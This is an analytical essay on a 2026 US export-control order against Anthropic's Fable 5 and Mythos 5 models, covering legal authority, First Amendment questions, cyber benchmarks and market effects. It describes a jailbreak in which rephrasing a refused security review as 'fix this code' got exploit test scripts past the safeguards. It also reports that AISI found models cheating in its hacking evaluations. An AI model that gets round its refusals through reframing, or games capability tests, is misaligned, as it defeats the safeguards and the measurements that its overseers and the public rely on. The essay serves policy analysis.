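The main technical change was a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. American programmers therefore got back a slightly less useful product. Anthropic also says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". That is hard to reconcile with the official's account that CAISI had found the company's first changes inadequate, unless CAISI thought the safeguards were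 strong in general but still wanted this gap closed.

### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic published four commitments on 30 June. It would give the government early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release. It would investigate serious jailbreaks quickly and tell officials about them. It would assign staff and computing power to joint research, and it would work with other developers on a voluntary standard for testing and security.

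The company also proposed a way to score jailbreaks, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The score would depend on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker needs to turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find the technique. By Anthropic's description, Amazon's finding would score low on the first two, because weaker models could do the same things and the technique unlocked only one behaviour. It might score higher on the last two, since asking a model to fix some code takes little skill. A shared score would not have settled the June dispute by itself, but it would have let the two sides argue about something more specific than whether the jailbreak was "serious".

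These promises closely resemble the voluntary framework in the executive order, but Anthropic made them under threat of a renewed licence requirement. Kessler told the House committee in July that other companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the executive order's procedure.

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 received its partial exemption, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) relays a report that two White House offices had raised concerns and that the administration would approve customers case by case. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary. The arrangement kept the model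 from most Americans as well as from foreigners, without any export order. OpenAI accepted it as a short-term step towards a wider release but objected to making it the long-term default, arguing that it keeps the best tools from users, businesses and the people who defend computer networks.

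## June to November 2026: is access to a hosted model an export?

Lutnick's letter was lawful only if Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were items under the EAR, letting a foreigner use them counted as an export, and he had the power to demand a licence. He cited two powers, either of which would have been enough, but one concerns military intelligence in a few countries and the other depends on a process for identifying technologies. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, so lawyers examined these points mainly in essays and notes to clients.

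### Whether a model is an item

The government's case is strongest for model weights. Under ECRA, technology includes information necessary to use an item, and nobody can run a model without its weights. BIS had already classified weights as technology in 4E091. Three days after the letter, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that weights were "the cleanest fit" for export controls.

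A control on weights alone would barely affect the public, because Anthropic's customers never receive the weights. It would mostly affect the company's foreign staff. Rozenshtein warned that it could shut out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the flaw that worried the government, and that over time American labs would struggle to hire foreigners.

Lutnick applied the licence requirement to the two models themselves. According to Mayer Brown, the Commerce Department had never before treated a model, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The EAR's definition of technology lists "models" alongside blueprints and diagrams, but the word has been there since at least 1996 and plainly does not refer to AI models.

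Technology also has to be information for developing, producing or using some item, and Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick did not name an item. He could probably have named software for attacking computers, some of which is on the control list. A court would then have had to decide whether a general-purpose model is "necessary" for developing such software, given that people wrote it for decades without such models.

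The *Harvard Law Review* essay suggests that Anthropic might have avoided the export restrictions under the exclusion for published items, which the essay interprets as covering widely disseminated software. This looks like a weak defence, because a published item has to be open to anyone. Hundreds of millions of people could use Fable 5, but none of them could copy the weights or pass them on, and Anthropic refused customers in China and Russia.

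### Whether using it is an export

What the government has to prove depends on where the user is and what the user receives.

| User | What the user receives | What the government has to show |
|---|---|---|
| A French engineer at Anthropic in San Francisco who works with the weights | The weights | That weights are technology |
| A Brazilian student in Boston | Replies | That a reply releases technology or source code |
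| A Canadian programmer in Toronto, or an American in a Paris hotel | Replies | That an item left the United States |

Giving the French engineer the weights is probably a deemed export. The main obstacle to treating the Boston student's access as one is BIS's 2016 definition of "release", which "potential access" to technology does not meet. As the *Harvard Law Review* essay argues, she never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code.

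The government's best argument is that a foreign lab can use a model's answers to reproduce part of its ability, a process called distillation, so providing those answers could amount to releasing the technology. Anthropic itself complained about distillation in February, so it could hardly deny the danger. The *Harvard Law Review* essay responds with the example of object code, from which a skilled person can, slowly and with difficulty, recover something like the source code. BIS nevertheless leaves object code out of the deemed-export rule, so it does not treat sharing something as a release of technology merely because the technology could be extracted from it that way.

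The analogy helps Anthropic only partly, because BIS expressly excluded object code and no such exclusion covers a chatbot's answers. The exclusion also applies only inside the United States, since a company that sends controlled object code to Toronto has exported software. A better argument may be that distillation produces a different model, with different weights, that behaves somewhat like the original. Distillation also takes a great many answers, while Lutnick's letter applied to a foreigner's first question. If enough answers together count as a release, the government would still have to specify how many.

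For the programmer in Toronto, the government does not need to prove a release, because sending an item out of the country is itself an export. But the model stays on its server, and BIS had told a company in 2014 that letting customers abroad use software that stayed on a server was not an export. Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied widely on BIS's cloud opinions and that they were still on the agency's website in June.

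Rozenshtein offers a more promising theory based on the model's reply, which does cross the border. Suppose the programmer asks for working code that exploits a flaw in a router. The reply may contain information necessary to develop a controlled hacking tool. If it does, Anthropic would have exported technology much as if an employee had emailed it to Toronto, and the government would not have to show that the reply revealed anything about how the model works.

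This theory covers only some replies, though. A corrected lease contains no controlled technology, but Lutnick barred that too. Even an answer about a software flaw may be outside the rules if it repeats published material or helps a company repair the flaw. To justify barring every reply, the government would have to argue that Anthropic's filters could not reliably catch the dangerous ones. Rozenshtein points out that this argument depends on how well the filters worked, which the two sides disputed.

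The *Harvard Law Review* essay also objects that Lutnick named the models rather than any class of answers, and that answers that do not exist yet are at most "potential access". Mayer Brown thinks BIS may have been concerned only with the models' offensive abilities. If so, the precedent threatens other cloud companies less, but this reading does not explain why the letter barred every use.

### A list of countries and a worldwide rule

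The military-intelligence section concerns diversion to certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but Lutnick applied it to every country and every foreign person.

The government can argue that a Chinese spy could pose as a customer in Canada, so any foreign account might give the Chinese government access to the models. GTG-1002 and the distillers all obtained Claude accounts even though Anthropic barred Chinese customers. Mayer Brown accepts that public reports of the models' ability to attack computers give the finding of risk a factual basis.

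But if that argument is enough, the list of countries has no purpose, because someone could divert almost any digital product through a third country. The argument is also a weak reason to bar the people Lutnick barred. A spy could pose as an American as easily as a Canadian, and a British engineer who has worked at Anthropic for years is an unlikely route to Chinese intelligence. According to the *Harvard Law Review* essay, Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. The section would probably have supported a letter about the named countries, but it is a poor basis for the one he wrote.

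### The interim power

Section 4817 is better suited to a worldwide rule because it is not limited to military-intelligence users in named countries. But several agencies are supposed to identify a technology, after public comment, before the Commerce Department imposes interim controls on it.

The department's best argument is that an interim control would be useless if it had to wait for all this. It could add that BIS gave the public notice in 2018, when it requested comments on artificial intelligence. But BIS was asking which technologies it should identify, and it never identified general-purpose models. If "interim" means "before anyone has identified the technology", the department can skip public comment whenever it is in a hurry. Lutnick could act quickly under the military-intelligence section, but only on a risk connected with certain countries, while section 4817 would let him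 impose a worldwide control after a slower process.

The four House members who wrote to Lutnick on 18 June raised this problem. Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, contains twelve questions. They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process before identifying the models and, if not, on what authority it had bypassed that process. They cited paragraph (b)(2)(B), although the requirement for public comment is in subsection (a). They also asked what facts supported the finding of a military-intelligence risk, whether open-weight models had the same capability, and what criteria the department would use to lift the requirement. They requested a response by 26 June, the day Lutnick partly relaxed the controls on Mythos 5.

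Kessler testified in July that BIS did not have to consult other departments. That is a reasonable answer for the military-intelligence section, which lets BIS act alone, but it does not answer the members' question about section 4817. They had asked how the government identified the technology, not how it reviews licences.

S&P Global reported that members of both parties criticised BIS at the hearing. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to single companies rather than open rules that apply equally to everyone. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinise the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", though he expected the government to develop more rules on releasing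 frontier models.

### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American company in San Jose that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the US government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that the company described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Legion asked the court to set the order aside and planned to seek an injunction while the case was pending.

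Legion claimed in its complaint that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports its argument that the government had exceeded its authority under both ECRA and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports another argument, that no current export classification covers access to a cloud-hosted model. Legion was right about that, since even 4E091 covered only weights. But this may not have helped it much, because the military-intelligence section applies to any item subject to the EAR, whether or not it is on the control list.

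ECRA makes such suits difficult by exempting decisions made under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge a federal agency for acting arbitrarily. A challenger has to show instead that the department exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution.

The government might have fallen back on IEEPA if its theory of exports had failed. The Treasury Department uses the Act for economic sanctions, and its Russia sanctions already cover some cloud-based services, so the government can sometimes restrict a service without calling it an export. But Congress barred the President from using the Act to control "informational materials", and Legion argued that this protected Fable 5 too. The *Harvard Law Review* essay also finds that the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter, and that the existing emergency order on communications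 technology deals with imports and foreign adversaries, not exports to everyone.

Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. Shutzer, one of its lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". By the time Legion dropped the suit, Lutnick had withdrawn the controls, 18 days after imposing them, so a court had little left to set aside. American courts sometimes decide such cases anyway, if the dispute ends too quickly for a court to rule on it and is likely to recur between the same parties. Lutnick had reserved the right to require a licence again, but Legion did not continue the case to argue that this exception applied.

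### The Remote Access Security Act

Five months before Lutnick's letter, the House of Representatives had voted 369 to 22 for a bill to give BIS clear authority over remote use. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains that an earlier version passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced a companion bill in December 2025, which went to the Senate Banking Committee. Mayer Brown still described the legislation as pending on 30 June 2026.

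The bill would let BIS require a licence for "remote access", meaning a foreign person's use of an item over a network from somewhere other than where the item is. The Commerce Secretary would first have to determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The definition includes reckless and negligent access, so a provider that checked its customers carelessly might be liable.

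This would largely end the argument over release for chatbots. Because the Brazilian student in Boston is a foreign person using a server in Virginia, BIS could require a licence for her without showing that she had learned anything about the weights. But the bill covers only items already subject to American export jurisdiction, so the government would still have to establish that the model is such an item, and published weights would not be covered. BIS would also have to write regulations specifying which items, users and uses need a licence.

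The bill's sponsors were thinking mainly of chips. Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips could still use them remotely in data centres elsewhere. Senator Dave McCormick, one of the sponsors, said that in such cases BIS "has no authority to require a license". On 26 June, two weeks after Lutnick's letter, two House members introduced a separate bill to help cloud companies report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reported that the two members also saw cloud rental of chips as a gap in the export rules.

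Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both take the Remote Access Security Act as a sign that present law does not cover remote use. The bill is fair evidence of what many lawmakers believed, but courts give it limited weight because it has passed only one chamber. The department could also argue that the House was clarifying existing law, as Congress sometimes does. The cloud opinions are stronger evidence against the department, because they were BIS's own advice and companies had relied on them for more than a decade. BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access deals with chips and servers, so it does not settle the question for models.

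### Whether weights are speech

The First Amendment limits even what Congress can authorise, and it matters most for a rule that would stop a developer from publishing weights. The opinion that protected Bernstein's source code is no longer binding, but a similar decision by another appeals court, *Junger v. Daley* (2000), still stands. That court favoured a less demanding test than the one for ordinary speech, because source code also makes machines do things.

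Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that weights differ from source code, which people use to explain ideas to each other. Weights function mainly as instructions for a machine, and people don't read the 405 billion numbers in Llama 3.1 to learn what Meta's engineers think.

Another essay in Lawfare, where Rozenshtein is an editor, takes nearly the opposite position. It argues that a language model is a model of expressive activity and so has a claim to count as "pure speech" itself. A court that agreed would apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to have a compelling interest and to use the least restrictive means of serving it. But it is hard to see why a file should be speech merely because its developer made it from other people's speech. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First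 Amendment Problem* points out that ChatGPT can name Paul as the best Beatle even if everyone at OpenAI disagrees, so its answers are not well understood as messages from one person to another. The essay still accepts that some laws on weights or outputs could be unconstitutional.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not weights. Yet it classifies restrictions on releasing open models or on API access as prior restraints, which are rules that make people get official permission before they speak. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints because they let an official silence someone before any harm has occurred. The two conclusions may be compatible, since a developer who releases a model usually publishes code and technical papers with it.

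Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. Someone who accepts Rozenshtein's view of weights could object that this would slow down a safety rule to protect a right that may not exist. A short deadline for licensing decisions, for instance, might not leave enough time to test whether a model can help with a biological weapon. Vagle's approach still seems more prudent for a government that wants its rule to last, because without such protections, a single ruling that weights are speech could invalidate the whole licensing system.

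The Supreme Court described the main protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. A censor must decide quickly, go to court to forbid a film, and carry the burden of proof. Courts also expect narrow written standards, so that officials cannot refuse a licence because they dislike the applicant. A rule on model weights might therefore specify which abilities are dangerous, how to test for them, and what result would justify a refusal. Under such a rule, the developer could publish if the department missed its deadline.

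The government's practice in 2026 differed greatly from this. Lutnick's licence requirement had no end date, and he did not have to persuade a judge. In October, Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) that the administration had still not released its framework for reviewing new models, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Londono warned in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (2026), an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and puts protected expression at risk.

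Even under the less demanding test, the government would have to show that the harm is real and that its rule would materially reduce it. If anyone can already download a foreign model with the same dangerous ability, a developer could argue that stopping an American company from publishing its own model wouldn't keep that ability from anyone. Under ECRA, officials weigh foreign availability as one factor among several, but it could decide a First Amendment case over published weights.

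## What the June order withheld, and from whom

No customer could use Fable 5 for the 18 days from 12 to 30 June 2026, and for the first 14 no customer could use Mythos 5 either. This was a short, rough natural experiment in what people lose when a government withdraws a frontier model. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when Anthropic switched it off, so few people can have come to depend on it. Hardly anyone collected figures on the losses, but the dispute led several groups to compare the two models with others that foreigners could still use.

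### What other models did with Amazon's examples

Anthropic tested whether other models could find the flaws in Amazon's report and write the one exploit that Fable 5 had produced. Its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, all found the same flaws. Anthropic tried at least eight models on the exploit, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them produced the same demonstration as Fable 5.

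Kimi K2.7 is the most important of these for judging the order, because a letter from Lutnick could not have stopped foreigners from using it. They could use GPT-5.5 only because the government had chosen not to restrict it.

Anthropic was a party to the dispute and wanted this result. It did not publish success rates or say how much prompting each model needed. Success rates matter because a model that finds a flaw once in fifty attempts is much less useful than one that finds it every time.

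The best outside check comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used open-source programs with publicly recorded flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but complied when asked to "fix this code". The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

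Anthropic calls the output a demonstration of an exploit, and Moussouris calls it a test. Both can be right, because a script that checks a repair usually has to attempt the attack that the repair should stop. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) notes that an attacker could use the same process to spot flaws.

Moussouris supports Anthropic's main point that this was routine work for any capable model. She was not a neutral judge, since Anthropic had picked her and she campaigned against the order, but she also sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that an administration official dismissed her as a "radical Democrat", a remark that does not address her description of the report. Some of the report's examples were publicly recorded flaws. A model may have read about these during training, so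 finding them is weak evidence that it could find new ones. The planted flaws were a better test, but she does not say how hard they were.

On this evidence, the order denied foreigners almost nothing that Amazon had shown Fable 5 could do.

### What Mythos 5 could do that others could not

An attacker who finds a flaw still has to write an exploit, which turns the flaw into control of the machine, and often has to chain several exploits to cross a network. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an analysis the research group published the day before the order, treats these abilities separately.

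Epoch AI found that models were already very good at detecting software flaws before Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had used several AI tools on their code. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw those tools had missed and raised four false alarms.

The results for exploits were different. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Mythos 5 was modestly better than Mythos Preview. On one benchmark of complete attacks, it succeeded 36.7% of the time, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Opus 4.8.

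The gap was wider for models that American law does not cover. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes scores on ExploitBench. This benchmark gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript and measures how powerful an attack the model can build from each. Mythos Preview scored 57.2%, GPT-5.5 40.7% and Opus 4.8 38.1%. GLM-5.2, which CAISI judged was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June, scored 21.4%.

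Lutnick was therefore protecting a real capability, but few foreigners could use it before his letter. Fable 5 passed most hacking questions to Opus 4.8, and only Glasswing partners had Mythos 5. To use the full capability, a hostile foreigner would have had to find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, get access through a partner, or steal the weights. Nobody had reported a universal jailbreak by 30 June. Officials suspected one partner, the South Korean telecommunications company, but they could ask Anthropic to cut off that company without closing the service. The order did nothing to prevent theft of the weights.

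The June order mainly denied hostile foreigners the chance to exploit a failure in Fable 5's safeguards. This mattered because a universal jailbreak would have given many people a much better hacking tool than any they could download. They still had GLM-5.2, which refused most openly malicious questions but never refused any of the ten exploit-writing tasks CAISI gave it. A criminal might well have got more help from this weaker model than from Fable 5 with its safeguards working.

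### How long the lead lasted

A control on a model can still be worthwhile if it delays attackers long enough for defenders to repair their software. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, has published results that help estimate the delay. AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. The model starts with access to one part of the network and must find its own way to a target.

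AISI's range "The Last Ones" has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. AISI also built a second range, "Cooling Tower", and later a much harder one, "Zero Energy", which it designed like a properly secured company network. AISI did not plant a way into Zero Energy.

| Results published in 2026 | Model | Weights | Range | Result |
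|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | Closed | The Last Ones | Finished 6 of 10 runs |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | Closed | Cooling Tower | Finished 3 of 10 runs |
| May | GPT-5.5 | Closed | The Last Ones | Finished 3 of 10 runs |
| July | GLM-5.2 | Open | The Last Ones | Reached step 11 on average |
| July | Kimi K3 | Open from late July | The Last Ones | Finished 1 of 10 runs |
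| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | Zero Energy | Finished no runs |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Closed | Zero Energy | Finished 11 runs; a technical fault stopped the twelfth |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed | Zero Energy | Finished 12 of 12 runs |

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the May results. By then GPT-5.5, which OpenAI sold to the public, finished The Last Ones half as often as Mythos Preview. So on this test, another American company had closed much of the gap a month before Lutnick's letter.

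American rivals took longer to catch up at writing exploits. In September, about three months after the order, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, so it had clearly passed Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 was only modestly better than Mythos Preview, so GPT-6 Astra had probably passed it too.

Open-weight models matter more than OpenAI's for judging a control on foreigners' access, because the government could have restricted OpenAI as well. CAISI and AISI tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July. According to CAISI, it built no complete exploit for any of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench. The best models built complete exploits for an average of 20.

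AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts open models' usual lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025. At that lag, an open model would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, counting from April, and Mythos 5 between October 2026 and January 2027, counting from June. If Lutnick had kept the control in place and extended it to OpenAI, it might have been useful for two to seven months. This is a loose estimate, and AISI warned that the lag does not predict how soon open models will repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

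These tests also measure ability under favourable conditions. The ranges have no security staff defending them, and AISI and CAISI switched off the American companies' outer safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot do. AISI reported in July that it had found models cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability.

The December results show how quickly such a lead loses its value. Six months after the government had treated Mythos-class hacking as an emergency, EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reported that the model had a perfect record on a far harder network. The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), although a setup error had given the model a head start. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the results by telling organisations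 to reassess their resilience, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers only OpenAI's models, so it cannot show when they overtook Mythos 5.

Lutnick's order lasted 18 days, so it could delay attackers by 18 days at most. The delay was also less useful than the estimate suggests. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders who have the best closed models to prepare, and the order took the best one away from them.

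### What defenders lost

Cody writes that Project Glasswing had identified more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software before the order. That is about 150 a day since April, so a complete stop of 18 days would have delayed the discovery of about 2,700 flaws.

This figure is probably much too high. Mythos 5 was three days old, so Glasswing partners had made nearly all their discoveries with Mythos Preview. Lutnick did not name Mythos Preview in his letter, and Anthropic said its other models were unaffected. If partners kept Mythos Preview, they lost only Mythos 5's modest improvement over it. But Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) describes both Mythos models as available to partners "before Friday", which suggests they lost both.

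The partners' other tools would also have made up some of the loss. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations was 142% above their 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had promised the project up to $100 million in free use, and part of the increase may reflect the extra searching this paid for. An organisation with the same budget could have searched with GPT-5.5. Nobody has published a count of flaws that went unrepaired because of the order, or identified a break-in that Mythos 5 would have prevented.

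Security professionals nevertheless objected at once. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, organised an open letter asking Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the controls. More than 40 people had signed by the evening of Sunday 14 June and nearly 150 by Tuesday 16 June. When SC Media counted the signatories, there were 126, including at least 26 current or former heads of corporate security and 21 chief executives. Employees of Google, Nvidia, Adobe and Zoom signed.

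The signatories wrote that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They pointed out that GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older models and Kimi K2.7 could also do the kind of code review described in Amazon's report. They complained that the government had taken "the best models away from defenders".

Zack Korman, a founder of the security company Embroidery, said these statements contradicted each other. He has a point, because defenders lost little by switching if other models were as good, and the government had more reason to worry about Mythos 5 if it was much better. Epoch AI's distinction removes some of the contradiction, because the signatories were right about reviewing code and wrong, or at least out of date, about writing exploits. Korman also noted that most defenders never had access to Mythos, because Glasswing was by invitation only.

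Most signatories had not read Amazon's report, so their letter is weak evidence of what the report contained. It is better evidence of what defenders need from a model, which the signatories know from their own work. Stamos told Axios that the government had set a precedent that American models "can't do defensive security research". Other experts feared that AI companies would remove useful abilities from their models to avoid the same treatment.

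Ordinary defenders lost less than the letter might suggest, because Fable 5 was never very useful for security work. Its safeguards blocked so many harmless requests that the signatories called them a "source of humor" on launch day. A hospital security team looking for vulnerabilities in its software would often have got its answer from Opus 4.8, which stayed available throughout.

### Businesses, foreign staff and programmers

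Businesses lost the model for everything else, such as drafting documents, analysing data and writing ordinary software. Neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners published how many people had tried Fable 5 in those three days, how many firms had put it into their products, or how much revenue anyone lost. Legion LegalTech, which called its harm existential in its lawsuit, is one of the few firms known to have described its losses publicly.

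Anthropic reopened its own services on 1 July, but promised customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds only that it would restore access as quickly as possible. A company that had switched to another model had to decide whether to switch back, knowing that Lutnick had reserved the right to require a licence again.

Anthropic's foreign employees lost access to the models they were helping to build. The order did not cover the many foreign-born engineers who have become citizens or hold green cards. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, therefore go too far in concluding that a ban on foreign nationals locks out most of the labs' own engineers. They rely on an estimate that up to 70% of technical staff at leading American labs are foreign-born, which includes those citizens and green card holders. The share of Anthropic's engineers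 that the order covered is unknown, but even a small number could have mattered if they included people who understood the safeguards that the government wanted repaired. The exemption of 26 June let these employees use Mythos 5 again.

The order still inconvenienced programmers after it ended, because Anthropic's new classifier blocks more of their harmless requests. When this happens, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic has not said how many more requests this affects.

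Even a small error rate matters, as an invented example shows. Suppose one coding request in 10,000 comes from an attacker, and the classifier catches 99% of these but wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests. Out of a million requests, it would flag 99 from attackers and about 10,000 from honest users. Those honest users would still get an answer, but from a weaker model.

Moussouris had predicted before the negotiations that any fix would make the model worse for defenders, because defenders and attackers make the same requests. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argues that the harm falls on organisations that most need help and will never qualify for Mythos. She adds that other American companies are under pressure to tighten their own filters. Attackers, meanwhile, could keep using GPT-5.5 and other models. Her argument is persuasive for routine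 code review, where substitutes were plentiful, but weaker for Mythos 5's ability to chain exploits, which few attackers could have replaced in June.

### Who gained

OpenAI was the most obvious winner. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* noted that GPT-5.5 stayed on sale, as did Daybreak, OpenAI's competing service for finding and repairing flaws. A customer who needed a strong model on the morning of 13 June could buy one from OpenAI. We don't know how many did, and the advantage was partly temporary, because OpenAI limited the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request two weeks later.

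Suppliers of open-weight models also saw an opportunity. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe three launches soon after the order as responses to it. The Chinese company Z.ai promoted GLM-5.2 as a model anyone could download and use regardless of borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana advertised its Fugu Ultra as having frontier capability "without the risk of export controls". Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, urged its customers worldwide to use open-weight models so they could control their own systems.

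These launches show that sellers expected foreign customers to be worried, but they are not evidence that the order prompted anyone to build the models, which take months to develop. Graylin and Rosenwasser date GLM-5.2's release to the day after Lutnick's letter, while CAISI says the open weights came out on 16 June. Either way, Z.ai must have trained the model well before 12 June, so the order could have affected only the timing of the launch and the advertising.

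Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that buyers moved, citing OpenRouter, a service developers use to send requests to many companies' models. Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2% of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026.

This striking rise is poor evidence of the order's effect. It began about a year and a half before Lutnick's letter, and Graylin and Rosenwasser do not separate the weeks before 12 June from the weeks after. The two percentages may not be directly comparable either, since one covers all traffic and the other only the most popular models. Price is another likely cause. AISI calculated that, at advertised prices, one long cyber-range run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Developers who watch their costs have good reason to choose the cheapest adequate model, with or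 without the order.

OpenRouter's figures could also miss the effect that Graylin and Rosenwasser care about most. A foreign bank or ministry that stopped trusting American suppliers might download GLM-5.2 and run it on its own machines, and OpenRouter would not record that use. Z.ai's market value is no clearer as evidence, because it rose from $7 billion when the company floated in January to $65 billion in mid-July, and those two figures do not show how much of the rise came after the order.

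A test would compare weekly sales to foreign customers before and after 12 June, for Anthropic and its rivals, along with downloads and cancelled contracts. Without those figures, it is reasonable to think that the order made some foreign governments and companies more cautious about American models, but it has not been shown that they switched to Chinese ones in large numbers because of it.

### Whether the government needed a ban on foreigners

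The government did get something from the order. Anthropic closed the gap that Amazon had found, and promised officials earlier testing of new models and quick warning of serious jailbreaks. It also agreed to show the government its reports on hackers before publishing them, and to join a government clearinghouse for software flaws. Outside the formal commitments, it set up a round-the-clock team to watch for jailbreak reports and a programme for outside researchers to submit them. These measures are useful for a company whose models were improving this quickly.

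Officials could also argue that they had to act on incomplete information. According to CyberScoop, they reasoned that if Americans could jailbreak Fable 5 within days of release, foreign adversaries could too. The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic's Fable 5* relays a claim from unnamed sources that the government suspected a China-linked group of already using Amazon's technique. It was unclear what evidence officials had. If they were right, a short pause to find out what the technique could do would have been sensible, even though it later turned out to reveal little.

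It is less clear how much of this was new. Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years, and officials had tested Fable 5's safeguards before its release. The new classifier is also only a modest gain if Anthropic's tests are accurate and eight other models could produce the same exploit. The promises about future models probably matter more.

None of those promises required Anthropic to keep foreigners out. When Lutnick withdrew the controls, Fable 5 returned to users worldwide, except in regions Anthropic already barred. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to some American organisations, and was still working with the government on access for its other Glasswing partners, both American and foreign. Foreign access to Fable 5 was probably not the danger, since better safeguards against one technique were enough to restore it.

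The ban seems to have been useful mainly for putting pressure on companies. OpenAI's agreement to limit GPT-5.6 on 26 June shows that a company might cooperate when asked, without a licence requirement. But OpenAI had just seen the government shut down a competitor's best models, and might have been less willing a month earlier. According to the administration's disputed account, officials had also asked Anthropic to cooperate, without success.

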